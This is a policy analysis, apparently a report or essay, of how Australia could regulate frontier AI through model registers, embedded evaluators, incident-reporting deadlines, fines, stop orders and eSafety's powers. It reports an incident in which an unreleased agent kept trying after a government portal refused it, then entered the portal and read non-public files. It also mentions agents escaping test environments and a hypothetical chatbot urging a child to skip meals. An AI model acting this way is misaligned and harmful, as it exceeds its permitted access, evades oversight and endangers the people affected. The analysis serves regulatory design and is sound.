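Stale entries are the easiest failure to detect. An official can ring each registered contact at 3 am Sydney time and record how many answer. The regulator can also compare its list with developers' public announcements. If a company has released four new versions and twice confirmed that its entry is unchanged, it probably didn't check the entry. Twice-yearly checks won't prevent stale entries unless officials also correct entries themselves, as they can under the infrastructure Act.

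A notice scheme can appear to work even if nobody reads the filings, because the number received keeps rising. Better measures of whether it works are how long officials take to open a filing and how many follow-up questions they ask. Services Australia took almost 36 hours to open OpenAI's email about the Medicare portal. The regulator could publish its median time to open a filing each year and drop any field that no official had used.

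Models can be approved by default if the law treats silence as consent once a deadline passes, or if overworked staff approve whatever is in front of them. Decisions then bunch up on the last permitted day, with few conditions and nearly identical reasons. A low refusal rate is weaker evidence of default approval than it seems, because developers may fix problems during the review, so the regulator should also count the changes applicants made. Treating silence as refusal would avoid automatic approval, but a staff shortage could then keep every new model out of Australia.

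Developers can also avoid a full filing by describing a new model as a version of an old one. McKernon and colleagues would let related models share a family entry, but ask for a full filing when a new version exceeds the family's most capable member by, for example, 20 per cent on a measure such as compute. They would also make every model in the family meet the strictest requirement that applies to any member, so that developers gain less by grouping unlike models.

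Their 20 per cent rule has a gap. If each version becomes the new baseline, a developer can raise compute by 19 per cent four times, doubling the total (1.19^4 ≈ 2.0), without a complete filing. Measuring every increase from the last complete filing would close the gap, because the second step would bring the total increase to 42 per cent. Signs of such avoidance include a model family that keeps growing and a run of increases just under the limit.

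*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large developers instead of particular models. A company would then gain little by renaming a model, because its main duties would stay the same. The regulator would still need a dated list of model versions to tell which one was running when an incident occurred.

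## Powers over testing, incident reports and release

A dated list of model versions helps an investigator only if the regulator can also examine the models and demand related records. The Australian proposals include independent testing, compulsory incident reports and penalties. They don't include a power to stop a model, although a British parliamentary committee recommended such a power in November 2026.

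### Evaluators inside the lab

According to Piper Alderman, the Joint Select Committee's final report envisages evaluators embedded in frontier labs with "employee-like access" to the labs' systems and activities. Outside testers usually get a login to a nearly finished model and a few weeks to use it. An evaluator with a staff member's access could also see unreleased models, internal test results and records of what AI agents had done, and could question the models' developers.

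The agent behind the Medicare incident was an unreleased model, so a tester who saw only released products would never have encountered it. An embedded evaluator might also have missed that run, since OpenAI had billions to review. The evaluator would be more useful checking the company's alarms, for example by asking how quickly they alert someone when an agent keeps trying after a website has refused it.

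*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by Britain's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, explains that the country's AI Security Institute relies on voluntary cooperation. This does not guarantee access to new models before release, or any action when officials and the company disagree about safety. An Australian statute should therefore give evaluators a right of access to unreleased models and to versions without their usual safeguards. It should also specify how long companies must keep agent records and when evaluators may take a concern straight to the regulator.

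Companies may not resist the general idea of independent evaluation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, included independent evaluators, testing and auditing in his principles for AI legislation in a November essay, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. But an "independent evaluator" can have much less access than a staff member, so the terms of access are likely to be harder to negotiate than the principle.

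### Labs that train abroad

The committee's alternative for labs that train abroad, which Piper Alderman also describes, would allow a foreign AI safety institute to do the evaluation. The leading labs train their models overseas, so this would probably be the usual route, and Australia might never place its own evaluator in a lab.

The weakness is that the foreign institute may have no legal right of access to the model. If Australia accepted a British evaluation of Model A, compliance with an Australian legal duty would depend on a British arrangement that the developer could end. The statute could allow a foreign evaluation only if the institute had the access that Australian law requires and could send its findings to Canberra. Otherwise, the developer would have to give access to an evaluator chosen by Australia or stop supplying the model there.

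Britain at least seems willing to help. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said he was opening the British institute's "capabilities and expertise" to other countries, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Australia would still need enough of its own specialists to judge whether a foreign evaluation was thorough.

### Who pays the evaluators and who checks them

Ministers have not said who would pay for evaluations. If each lab hired its own evaluator, the evaluator could lose its next contract by writing a harsh report. Public funding avoids that conflict of interest but would quickly strain the Australian AI Safety Institute. If ten evaluators covered five labs and each evaluator cost A$500,000 a year, including travel and security vetting, the total would be A$5 million, two-thirds of the Institute's reported budget.

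A levy is the better choice. The regulator would collect A$1 million from each of the five labs and would choose and assign the evaluators, so no lab could pick or dismiss its own. The levy would be about 0.05 per cent of turnover for Model A's developer. Model B's developer should pay only if the regulator designates its model for full evaluation.

The evaluators also need checking, because they may grow loyal to colleagues they see every day or hope for a job at the lab. The regulator could rotate them every two years, ban them from holding shares in the companies they examine, and make them wait a year before joining one. A second team could repeat a sample of their tests. These rules would shrink an already small pool of candidates, which is a reason to recruit abroad rather than drop the rules.

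### Early access for the Signals Directorate

In its October letter, the committee proposed that companies training frontier models in Australia give the Australian Signals Directorate early access to new models. Piper Alderman's summary of the final report refers more generally to Australian agencies, which could include the Institute. The choice of agency matters because the Directorate both protects government networks and conducts offensive cyber operations, so a developer or the US government might suspect that it wanted the model for attacks.

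The statute could allow early access only for finding and fixing weaknesses in Australian systems, and set a period for it. If that period were the thirty days before release, early access to Model A would begin on 2 August 2027, based on its planned release date. The committee's condition depends on training in Australia, so it would not cover Model A. A condition based on supply to Australians would, though it might lead some companies to release their models later in Australia than elsewhere.

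### What a developer should have to report

The rapid review's recommendation on compulsory reporting does not mention near misses. They appear only in the next recommendation, on supporting and protecting people who report, according to *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), an article on Bot Mutiny, a site that tracks AI incidents. Under that wording, a company might have to report an agent that broke into a hospital's network but only be encouraged to report one that nearly did. The British committee wants reporting to be compulsory in both cases, as the Society for Computers & Law (SCL) notes.

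A near miss is an event that would have been an incident if one more safeguard had failed. The Medicare portal refused the agent several times before the agent found a way in, according to the German news agency dpa in Rhein-Zeitung's *Nach OpenAI-Vorfall*, and the agent could then read non-public files and write data to the internal server. If the portal had refused it once more and the agent had given up, the event would have been a near miss, with the same fault in the agent but no damage.

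*Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says an American bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require a report within 72 hours of any loss of control, even without proof of injury or financial loss. The author, who is not a lawyer, reads this as covering every model that breaks out of its test environment. The author argues that labs might have to make models that don't try to escape, because no networked environment is perfectly secure. A lab could also file fewer reports by monitoring its models less closely, so a broad reporting duty needs a monitoring duty too.

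Treating every near miss as an emergency would overwhelm the regulator. If a company ran a billion agent tasks a month and one in a million ended in a blocked attempt to get past a control, it would have 1,000 near misses to report each month. A sensible Australian rule would set different reporting deadlines for different kinds of event.

| Event | Example | Report |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing danger | An agent is still active in a hospital's network | A telephone call at once and a written notice within 24 hours |
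| Completed incident | An agent entered a government system without permission | Within 72 hours |
| Serious near miss | An agent escaped its test environment but a firewall stopped it | Within 15 days |
| Minor near miss | A website refused an agent's repeated attempts | A monthly summary of numbers and patterns |

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the American think tank CSIS, points out that New York's and California's laws impose their duties only on developers. Australia could go further and require cloud companies that host frontier models here to report incidents they notice. Developers would still have to report incidents themselves, because a host may see strange traffic without knowing which model caused it.

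### How the existing deadlines compare

The EU's AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The voluntary code of practice sets deadlines in days, which vary with the harm.

| Law | Deadline | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|
| EU, with the code | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm | When the developer learns of the model's involvement |
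| California | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | When the developer discovers the incident or the danger |
| New York | 72 hours | When the developer learns of the incident |

The table applies each deadline hypothetically to the Medicare incident. The agent reached the files on 19 June 2026. OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August and emailed Services Australia on 10 September. The EU row uses the five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches.

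| Rule | Due date, counted from discovery | Email late by | Due date, counted from occurrence | Email late by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | 17 August | 24 days | 24 June | 78 days |
| California | 27 August | 14 days | 4 July | 68 days |
| New York | 15 August | 26 days | 22 June | 80 days |

OpenAI would have missed every deadline, even California's when counted from discovery. But probably none of the three laws required a report. California's definition mostly depends on death, bodily injury or catastrophic risk, and New York's amended definition is closely similar. The EU code mentions cyberattacks, but a lawyer could argue that taking aggregate statistics was not serious. Reports under each law also go to that jurisdiction's own authority, so filing on time in Brussels or Sacramento would not have notified anyone in Canberra. Australia would gain little from copying a deadline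 unless it also wrote a wider definition and named an Australian recipient.

Counting the reporting deadline from when an incident occurs produces earlier dates but is unfair as a general rule. OpenAI would have been in breach by early July at the latest, over a month before its security team recorded the incident. Counting from discovery is too lenient on companies that rarely check their records, because they rarely discover incidents. It also leaves room for argument over when a suspicion becomes a discovery.

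The statute could start a 72-hour reporting period when the company has reasonable grounds to believe that an incident occurred, and separately require it to review, within 14 days, the records of agents that use outside websites. In the Medicare case, the review would have been due by 3 July and the report by 6 July, 66 days before the email. The first report should need to include only the affected system, the time and a contact, with a fuller account to follow.

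Even 72 hours may be too long to wait before reporting a live attack. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke said the time between detecting a software weakness and exploiting it had fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours, HeadTopics reports. Britain's planned Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require reports of serious attacks within 24 hours, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. That bill covers essential services and their suppliers, which are often the victims, but the same urgency applies to a developer whose agent is the attacker.

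### Limited-use protection and negligence

A company that must report its own failures has a reason to disclose as little as possible. Limited-use protection is meant to remove that reason by restricting how officials may use the report. Australia's Cyber Security Act 2024 already protects some information this way, including compulsory reports of ransomware payments. The Joint Select Committee recommends extending the protection so that regulators could not penalise a company using information it had to give certain authorities about possible unauthorised activity. Regulators could still investigate independently and impose a penalty based on other evidence.

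The regulator can still fine a developer for negligence it has reported, if other evidence shows that negligence. Suppose Model A's developer switches off an alarm to save money, and its agent then spends two days inside a hospital's network. The developer reports this within 72 hours and admits that the alarm was off. The regulator can't base a fine on that admission, but it can ask the hospital for its server records, order the developer to produce its logs and question the engineer who disabled the alarm.

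That result depends on how the bill treats evidence found after a report. The regulator would often start an investigation because of the report, and the company could argue that everything found afterwards came from protected information. If the statute allowed this argument, the protection would cover almost any negligence, because outsiders seldom learn of these incidents on their own. The bill should say that a report may prompt an investigation, and that records which existed before the report remain usable even if the company attaches them to it.

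The protection should not cover false or late reports, or penalties for failing to report. OpenAI's email would have been too late to qualify under a 72-hour deadline. The protection also should not stop the regulator from using a report to protect the public, for instance by ordering the developer to restore the alarm or by warning other hospitals. Otherwise, officials could know that an agent was dangerous and be unable to act.

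HeadTopics says companies that report on time can expect "some protection from penalties", which could be broader than limited use. Protecting a company from penalties would excuse its conduct, however strong the other evidence. Limited use protects only the report, which is enough to encourage candour without excusing negligence. The existing cyber rules leave room for criminal investigations, so the government also has to decide whether police can use a protected report to investigate the new offence that the rapid review suggested. If they can, companies will write guarded reports.

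### How large the fines would be

| Law or proposal | Maximum fine | Model A's developer | Model B's developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The higher of 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | €60 million | €15 million |
| California | US$1 million per violation | US$1 million | Not covered |
| New York | US$1 million, then US$3 million for later violations | US$1 million, then US$3 million | Not covered |
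| Australia, if it copied the digital duty of care bill | A$109.2 million | A$109.2 million | A$109.2 million |

The maximum EU penalty is 3 per cent of turnover for Model A's developer and 15 per cent for Model B's. The fixed amount sets the maximum for every company with turnover below €500 million, so the smaller developer faces a heavier penalty relative to its size. That may be deliberate, since a small company's model can do great harm, but a regulator that began with the maximum could close the business.

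For the larger developer, €60 million is about 11 days' turnover. New York's US$1 million is less than five hours' turnover, and a company might well accept it to avoid a week's delay to a release. Fines that grow each day work better against continuing breaches. A bipartisan bill in the US House of Representatives would allow civil penalties of up to $2 million a day, and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency shutdown order, according to the office of Ted Lieu, one of its Democratic sponsors. Model A's developer earns about $5.5 million a day, so it could cover the $2 million penalty from revenue but would lose money by defying a shutdown order.

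Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, doubts that fines can work. Bot Mutiny quotes him from the Guardian as saying, "These companies are incredibly wealthy, and it's almost impossible to fine them enough." He wants the people in charge to be criminally liable. Walsh is right about fines the size of the American ones, but a fine set as a percentage of worldwide turnover grows with the company. Australia's greater difficulty may be collecting a fine from a developer with no assets here. The law could make payment a condition of staying in the Australian market, which would give the company a commercial reason to pay.

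### What "failure to prevent" would require prosecutors to prove

The rapid review left the Attorney-General's Department free to propose this offence, criminal penalties for egregious breaches of regulation, or both. On the wording of the offence that Bot Mutiny reports, prosecutors would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that:

- the company was responsible for developing the model;
- the model engaged in harmful conduct;
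- the company failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm.

They would not have to prove that anyone at the company intended the harm or knew of it, which is the main obstacle to using ordinary hacking offences. The question would instead be whether the company acted reasonably. Its published safety framework could become important evidence, since a developer that promised to monitor its agents and didn't would struggle to show that it had acted reasonably. Companies might respond by promising less, unless the regulator sets minimum contents for the framework.

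Under Australia's existing offence of failing to prevent foreign bribery, the company has to prove that it had adequate procedures, whereas the review's wording seems to make the prosecution prove that reasonable steps were missing. The difference would matter for AI because the evidence is on the developer's servers, often overseas. Putting the burden on the company would make convictions easier, but it is a serious step for a technology with few settled standards of care. If Parliament keeps the burden on prosecutors, it should at least require developers to preserve their agent logs.

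In a case like the Medicare incident, prosecutors could point out that the agent lacked the safeguards of public models, ignored repeated refusals and went unnoticed for up to 54 days. OpenAI could reply that the behaviour was new, the portal had a weakness and the harm was small. "Harmful conduct" has no published definition, and a court might decide that reading aggregate statistics doesn't meet it. Albanese did not directly answer when reporters asked whether the incident would have breached the proposed laws, according to Bot Mutiny. The police have told Parliament they see "no identified need for further law enforcement action at this stage", Information Age reports. A new offence would not normally apply to conduct in June 2026.

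Responsibility for a modified model would be harder to settle. If an Australian firm removed a published model's safeguards and the modified model attacked a bank, both the original developer and the firm might count as responsible for developing it. The offence as described also applies to companies, so it would not by itself create the personal liability Walsh wants. Parliament would have to add a duty on directors or senior managers.

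### Powers to pause training and prohibit release

In a report published on 18 November 2026, the British committee recommends a regulator separate from the AI Security Institute. The regulator could pause high-risk training and testing, delay or prohibit deployment, and suspend services whose risks nobody can control. Ministers would decide which risks society should accept, the institute would supply technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the limits. SCL adds that a material change in a model's capabilities, safeguards or use should trigger a new assessment.

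These are recommendations, and British law gives no regulator such powers now. Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* reports that another parliamentary committee, on human rights, found in September that regulators could neither test AI systems before release nor block those with unacceptable risks. Burnham has since asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with evaluation, which is considerably weaker than a power to stop them.

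No published proposal from the Australian Government or the Joint Select Committee goes as far as the British report. The ministers' regulator would enforce penalties after a company broke a rule. The committee's infrastructure licence could perhaps be used to close a data centre, but it would cover the building and its operator, not the model. The unions' call for licensing might imply a power to refuse a model, although they have not published a scheme. The European Commission can already restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market.

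Australia should probably have a narrower version of the British power. Without one, a regulator that learned of a dangerous model could only begin penalty proceedings and wait, or ministers might improvise, as the US government did when its order in June led Anthropic to suspend two models. The power should let officials restrict one function or one group of customers before they suspend a whole service. A hospital whose records system depends on a model could suffer more from a sudden shutdown than from the risk that prompted it. An emergency order might last 14 days unless the regulator renewed it with written reasons, and the developer should be able to appeal quickly to a court or tribunal.

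The order also has to be technically possible to carry out. The American bill would require covered companies to keep the means to stop a model's operations, cut off users, suspend risky accounts or uses, and shut the model down completely. The Homeland Security secretary would have a role, in consultation with the director of national intelligence, according to another page from Ted Lieu's office. An Australian law could also require companies to be able to suspend supply to Australian customers alone and to prevent their agents from contacting a named Australian system, which are abilities that matter more to a small market.

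### What a stop order can reach

| Situation | Whom Australia could order | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| A model trains in Australia | The developer and the data centre | The run stops, though the developer may restart it abroad |
| A model runs abroad and Australians buy access | The developer, resellers and app stores | Ordinary sales here stop |
| An unreleased model runs abroad | The developer, if it does business here | Depends largely on the developer's cooperation |
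| Anyone can download the model's weights | Australian hosts and businesses | Hosted copies disappear, but private copies remain |

A stop order would have most force over training done in Australia, but frontier training currently takes place mostly overseas. The British committee admits that most developers of the most advanced models have their headquarters in the United States or China, outside Britain's reach. Australia has the same problem, and its smaller market gives it less bargaining power.

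An order against Model A would have a mostly commercial effect. The developer would have to refuse Australian accounts, and local banks and agencies would stop using the product on legal advice. Some individuals would get around the block by appearing to connect from another country. The order would not protect Australian websites from Model A's agents in other countries, because an agent in California can reach a Sydney server whether or not Australians can buy access to the model.

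The prototype behind the Medicare incident would have been harder still to stop. It was not on sale, so a ban on supply would have had no effect, and officials didn't know it existed until nearly three months after the breach. If they had known, they could have told OpenAI to keep its agents away from Australian government systems or risk losing its Australian business. Companies do sometimes pause voluntarily, but they can resume whenever they want. OpenAI postponed the release of a new model over safety concerns days after the incident became public, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*, a Romanian report based on the BBC's.

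Once a developer publishes a model's weights, an Australian order can get copies removed from local cloud services and make it risky for businesses to keep using them, but it cannot get a copy deleted from a criminal's computer or a server in another country. The British committee notes that Chinese developers increasingly publish their models this way, and that these models are difficult to control once released. For such models, the order has to come before publication. A duty to give 30 days' notice before publishing frontier weights would allow time to issue one, though Australia could enforce that duty only against developers that want to keep doing business here.

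## Placing the regulator beside eSafety and other agencies

Some agency has to receive such notices and issue such orders. The obvious candidate is eSafety, the online safety regulator, which already deals with AI companies, many of them foreign, under the Online Safety Act 2021. But its powers concern what people see and do online, such as a chatbot telling a child to stop eating, so it can do very little about a lab that guards an unreleased model badly.

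### What eSafety can require of AI companies now

The Act regulates companies largely through binding industry codes and standards. Industry bodies draft the codes and eSafety registers them. If a draft falls short, eSafety can write a standard itself. The broadest category of service, the "designated internet service", covers most websites and apps. *A Digital Duty of Care for Australia* (2026), an Australian Government issues paper, puts many chatbots and image generators in that category.

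The standard for these services took effect in December 2024. It requires generative AI services that could produce child sexual abuse or pro-terror material to reduce that risk, and platforms that distribute models to set and enforce terms of use against such material. In November 2025 Hugging Face, the largest of these platforms, tightened its terms after eSafety raised concerns.

Companion chatbots, which act as a friend or partner, come under newer codes on age-restricted material. Since March 2026, their providers have had to keep sexual and self-harm content from children, often by checking users' ages. eSafety says these codes apply alongside the earlier ones on illegal material.

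eSafety can also demand information. In October 2025 it sent transparency notices to four companion chatbot companies, including Character.AI, asking how they protected children. Removal notices are less useful against chatbots. They work for a fake nude image that somebody has posted, but a chatbot writes each answer afresh in a private conversation, so there is usually nothing to take down.

A company that breaks a standard risks a civil penalty of up to 150,000 penalty units, or $49.5 million at $330 a unit.

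### The digital duty of care

Parliament passed the digital duty of care on 25 November 2026, by 36 votes to 23 in the Senate and 97 to 43 in the House of Representatives. Diario Popular's *Australia aprobó una ley que multará a las plataformas digitales* (2026) reported that the law still needed Royal Assent, the last formal step, and that its duties would start 12 months after that, perhaps in December 2027. The existing codes and standards apply until then.

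The new duty requires anyone responsible for an online service to ensure a safe online environment, so far as is reasonably practicable. The details below come from the September exposure draft, the Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), which Parliament amended before passing. Under the draft, a provider must assess its service's risks in writing at least once a year and before any change that could add new ones. eSafety can order the provider to fix a failure and to name a contact who lives in Australia. Anything officials serve on that contact counts as served on the provider, and a frontier AI law would do well to copy this clause.

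The duty of care seems to require no regular filing and create no register, so eSafety has to know which company to ask. The draft law requires platforms only to keep their risk assessments for six years and hand them over within 30 days of a request, and Diario Popular describes the final law in the same way. However, Goel (2026) writes in *Australia's new digital law could cost Big Tech billions* that platforms must submit the assessments every year.

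During the bill's passage, the House added a rule on chatbots that simulate emotional intimacy and encourage children to depend on them. Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions* explains that children may still use chatbots, but services must protect them from this behaviour. Some headlines nevertheless called the rule a ban.

The penalties also grew. WPXI's *Australia passes online safety law* reports that the Greens added an alternative maximum of 5 per cent of global revenue, which applies if it is higher than the government's A$109.2 million. If Model A's developer has A$2 billion in turnover, 5 per cent is A$100 million, so its maximum stays at A$109.2 million. The percentage sets the maximum only when revenue exceeds A$2.184 billion. The drafters of the frontier bill now have a precedent for revenue-based fines that they lacked a month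 earlier.

The law also replaces the codes and standards, including the rules written specifically for model-sharing platforms. These platforms will probably still owe the general duty, but what it requires of them will depend on guidelines that the draft says eSafety "may" publish. eSafety should have guidelines for model-sharing platforms ready before the standard lapses.

### Where online safety law stops

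| Event | Does the duty of care apply? |
|---|---|
| A companion chatbot encourages a child to stop eating | Yes |
| A chatbot explains how to break into a hospital's network | Probably, as instruction for a crime |
| A released agent breaks into the network by itself | Arguable |
| An unreleased agent does the same | Probably not |
| A thief copies a model's weights | No |
| A developer skips safety tests during training | No |

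The third row is the hardest to decide. The draft's list of seriously harmful material and conduct is mostly about encouraging, threatening or instructing people, and an agent that breaks into a network does none of these. But a provider's risk assessment must cover "all reasonably foreseeable risks" of harm from its service in Australia, and the provider must take effective measures in response. eSafety could argue that break-ins by a public agent are now foreseeable. The minister could also add them to the list by legislative instrument.

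Neither route helps with the last three rows, because the duty falls on whoever runs an online service, and a lab prototype is probably not an online service. The duty would not have covered the agent behind the Medicare incident, however broad the minister made the list.

eSafety's testing powers have the same limit. The draft lets its staff open accounts under false identities to test a service and generate material with AI, so an official could pose as a 14-year-old and see how a chatbot responds. The official would see only the public product with its filters on. The draft also excludes material that it would be a crime to produce or hold, so these accounts give no clear authority to check whether an image generator will make child abuse images, which is one of the things eSafety most needs to know. DIGI, a technology lobby group, objects to the false accounts on privacy grounds, according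 to Biometric Update's *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care with fines tied to global revenue* (2026).

### What the X Corp cases show about enforcement

eSafety has fought two important court cases against X Corp, the American company that runs the social network X. It lost on the reach of a removal order and won on the duty to answer questions.

The first case followed the stabbing of a bishop during a live-streamed church service in Sydney in April 2024. eSafety ordered X to remove 65 posts showing the attack. X blocked them for users in Australia, but people there could still see them with a VPN. The Federal Court at first ordered X to hide the posts worldwide. In May, Justice Geoffrey Kennett refused to extend that order. The Act required X to take all reasonable steps, and he held that these did not include deciding what people in every other country could see. He also thought an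 American court would be unlikely to enforce such an order. eSafety dropped the case in June.

The second case began in February 2023, when eSafety sent Twitter a transparency notice with questions about how it dealt with child sexual exploitation. eSafety found the answers incomplete and issued an infringement notice for $610,500. X argued that it did not have to answer because Twitter, which had received the questions, ceased to exist when it merged into X Corp that March. Justice Michael Wheelahan rejected the argument in October 2024, and three appeal judges agreed with him in July 2025.

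The second case is somewhat encouraging for a frontier regulator, since most of the regulator's work would be asking foreign companies for information. But about 21 months passed between the infringement notice and the appeal judgment, longer than many models stay at the frontier. Changing its corporate form gave X extra time, though no exemption. A frontier statute should state explicitly that every filing duty passes to a successor company. This already matters for AI, because X has belonged to the same group as the model developer xAI since 2025.

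The first case shows the risk of orders that depend on foreign courts. An Australian order to halt a training run in California would probably fare no better than the order to hide posts worldwide. An order to keep AI agents out of Australian government systems has a better chance, even though the company would carry it out abroad, because it protects something in Australia and doesn't affect users in other countries.

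Smaller companies often give in sooner. In November 2025 a British company behind several widely used "nudify" sites, which make fake nude images from ordinary photographs, cut off Australian users after a formal warning. Under the draft of the new law, eSafety can also bypass such companies by ordering app stores and search engines to remove a nudify app or links to it within 24 hours. Apple, Google and the cloud companies that might resell a banned model have offices in Australia and much more to lose.

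### What the Institute has to work with

The Australian AI Safety Institute has technical staff but no power to compel anyone. Ministers set it up inside the industry department without an Act of its own, so it needs developers' consent to access their models, and a later minister could shrink or abolish it without asking Parliament. Its reported budget of A$7.5 million a year would pay for 30 people at A$250,000 each, with nothing left for computing.

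In July 2026 ministers briefly described the institute's work in the Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities*. The institute was testing frontier systems, had started research with the national science agency CSIRO, and had finished a project with the Gradient Institute on the risks that arise when many AI agents interact. It also belongs to an international network of similar institutes. The release does not name the developers whose models the institute tests or give the terms of testing. If those terms allow a developer to withdraw a model partway through a test, the proposed regulator cannot safely rely on the results to build a case.

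When the government announced the Institute in November 2025, it wanted the Institute to be an industry watchdog that would help ensure AI companies obeyed Australian law, iTnews reported, but it did not detail the powers it would need. A year later, ministers gave enforcement to the proposed regulator instead.

### Four places to put the regulator

| | New statutory body | Division of eSafety | Powers for the Institute | Coordinator over existing agencies |
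|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Strong, if the law protects its head | Strong in law, exposed in politics | Weak inside a department | Weak if it answers to a minister |
| Technical staff | Has to recruit or borrow them | Few who can test frontier models | The best of the four, but few | None of its own |
| Speed | Slowest to open | Fairly quick | Fairly quick | Quickest |
| Cost | Highest | Moderate | Moderate | Lowest |
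| Testing and enforcement | Separate, if the Institute tests | Separate, if the Institute tests | The same people do both | Separate, but spread thinly |

**Cost** is a poor reason to choose a worse arrangement, because the specialists cost about the same wherever they sit. Suppose the work needs 40 people at A$250,000 each, or A$10 million a year. A separate body might need another A$3 million for its own lawyers, payroll and secure computers. If five large labs paid for everything through a levy, each would pay A$2.6 million instead of A$2 million.

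A coordinator could start within weeks, and the Office of AI in the Prime Minister's department already does some policy coordination. Better coordination would have helped after the Medicare incident, when officials told the Institute only because a minister's office had asked about it. But a coordinator can only direct the use of powers that some agency already has, and no agency could order a lab to guard its weights better.

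Giving the Institute powers would put them with the people who understand the models. But labs tend to speak freely to testers who can't fine them. If a tester could turn an engineer's frank remark into a penalty case, the company would send a lawyer to every meeting. A British parliamentary committee wants to keep the UK's regulator and institute separate. A statutory right of access would make the Institute less dependent on goodwill, but it wouldn't lead labs to volunteer a warning that something looks wrong. The Institute also sits in the department that tries to attract AI investment, so its minister might ask a company to build a data centre in the same week that his officials propose to fine it.

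eSafety has the best practical case. It has investigators, lawyers who have faced a hostile American company in court, and, under the new law, power to question people on oath. The draft also lets any other Act give it further functions, so Parliament would not have to rebuild the agency. Against that, Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026) says that eSafety has struggled to police the technology companies for lack of resources and enforcement powers. It will have to put the whole duty of care into effect in late 2027, at about the time frontier duties might begin. A small AI team would compete for staff with thousands of complaints about children.

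The bigger problem with placing the new powers in eSafety is political, because it would tie them to a law that one of the two main parties wants to abolish. Opposition leader Angus Taylor calls the duty of care "authoritarian" and has promised to repeal it if his party wins the 2028 election, and the American ambassador says it will push platforms to censor lawful speech. Frontier safety, by contrast, has not become a dispute about speech, and a senior Liberal senator signed the Joint Select Committee's October letter.

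That leaves a new statutory body, which ministers have proposed. It would take time to set up, but eSafety's structure suggests a way to shorten the delay. The Commissioner holds an independent office, but the draft refers to her officers as staff of the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), the broadcasting and telecommunications regulator. A frontier AI commissioner could likewise use an existing agency's offices, payroll and computers while making decisions independently. The host agency should not be the industry department, and it would need secure rooms for developers' test results, which may rule out ACMA.

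The Institute would carry out the tests under a written agreement with the commissioner and would have a statutory right of access to the models. If the commissioner decides not to act on a serious finding, the Institute should have to publish a summary of its findings so that outsiders know the two disagreed.

### A chatbot that harms a child and leaks data

Suppose Model A's developer runs a companion app built on the model. By February 2028, the duty of care and a frontier law with a 72-hour reporting rule are both in force. A 14-year-old in Hobart has talked to the app every night for a month. It calls itself her closest friend and encourages her to skip meals. On 7 February, a fault in its memory feature also shows her parts of other people's conversations, including names and medical details. The fault affects 4,000 Australians.

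| Date | Who acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | Her father | Complains to the company and to eSafety |
| 8 February | eSafety | Tests the app with an account posing as a child, and demands records |
| 8 February | Developer | Confirms the leak and switches off the memory feature |
| 9 February | eSafety | Asks for the app's risk assessment |
| 11 February | Developer | Last day to report to the frontier regulator |
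| 9 March | Developer | Last day to finish assessing the data breach |
| 10 March | Developer | Last day to hand over the risk assessment |

eSafety should act first, because a child is in danger and the harm is plainly its subject. Its route is less direct than her father might expect. The Australian Government's issues paper explains that, outside the existing complaint schemes, eSafety will not investigate individual content unless it needs to in order to deal with a systemic failure. The scheme for bullied children suits messages from a person who means to hurt a particular child, and a chatbot's answer fits it badly. eSafety would therefore use the complaint as a sign of a wider fault and try to reproduce it. If the test account gets the same advice about meals, it has a case against the service.

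The family can sue under the new law. The government may appoint an ombudsman later, but during the House debate Labor rejected an amendment to give the telecommunications ombudsman that role, according to TechRadar's *Australia government wants to ban AI chatbots that create ‘emotional intimacy’* (2026). For now, the father might have to deal with eSafety about his daughter and the privacy regulator about the leak.

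The privacy regulator is the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner. Under the Privacy Act, a company that suspects a serious data breach has 30 days to assess it. If serious harm to anyone is likely, the company must notify the regulator and the people affected as soon as practicable. Because this breach involves medical details, the company can probably determine whether serious harm is likely within a day or two, and it should not wait until March.

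The frontier regulator needs to know whether the fault lies in the app or in Model A, since hundreds of other businesses may use the model. It would ask the Institute to find out. eSafety could send the Institute its test transcripts but should leave out the girl's name. If an ordinary programming error in the app caused the leak, the frontier regulator would have little more to do. But if the model bypassed the barrier between users' memories, the frontier regulator should take over that part of the case and warn the other businesses.

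Other agencies would get involved only in certain circumstances. The Australian Signals Directorate would help if an outsider had exploited the fault. The competition and consumer regulator, the ACCC, would act if the developer had advertised the app as private or safe for children. A bank that had offered the chatbot to its customers would have to report a material security incident to the prudential regulator, APRA, within 72 hours.

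### Where the duties collide

The developer must first decide what to keep. eSafety wants the conversations as evidence, while the 4,000 people whose details leaked want every stray copy deleted. It would be sensible to seal one copy that only investigators can open and delete the rest, but an engineer who receives both demands on the same afternoon may delete too much.

Limited-use protection for incident reports is harder to reconcile with eSafety's powers. Under the draft online safety law, eSafety can demand evidence about the events in a protected report, and a company can't refuse on the ground that the answer would incriminate it. The draft gives only individuals some protection against self-incrimination. The limited-use protection would be worthless if eSafety could also demand a copy of the report. Piper Alderman notes that the November announcement did not mention limited-use protection.

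The remedies can conflict too. eSafety might order the app to turn off its memory for children. The company would then have to check users' ages, which usually means collecting more personal data. The draft requires companies to weigh the loss of privacy against the risk, but it doesn't specify who decides if eSafety and the privacy regulator disagree on the balance. The frontier regulator might also want the company to keep longer records of what its model does.

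### Provisions that would close the gaps

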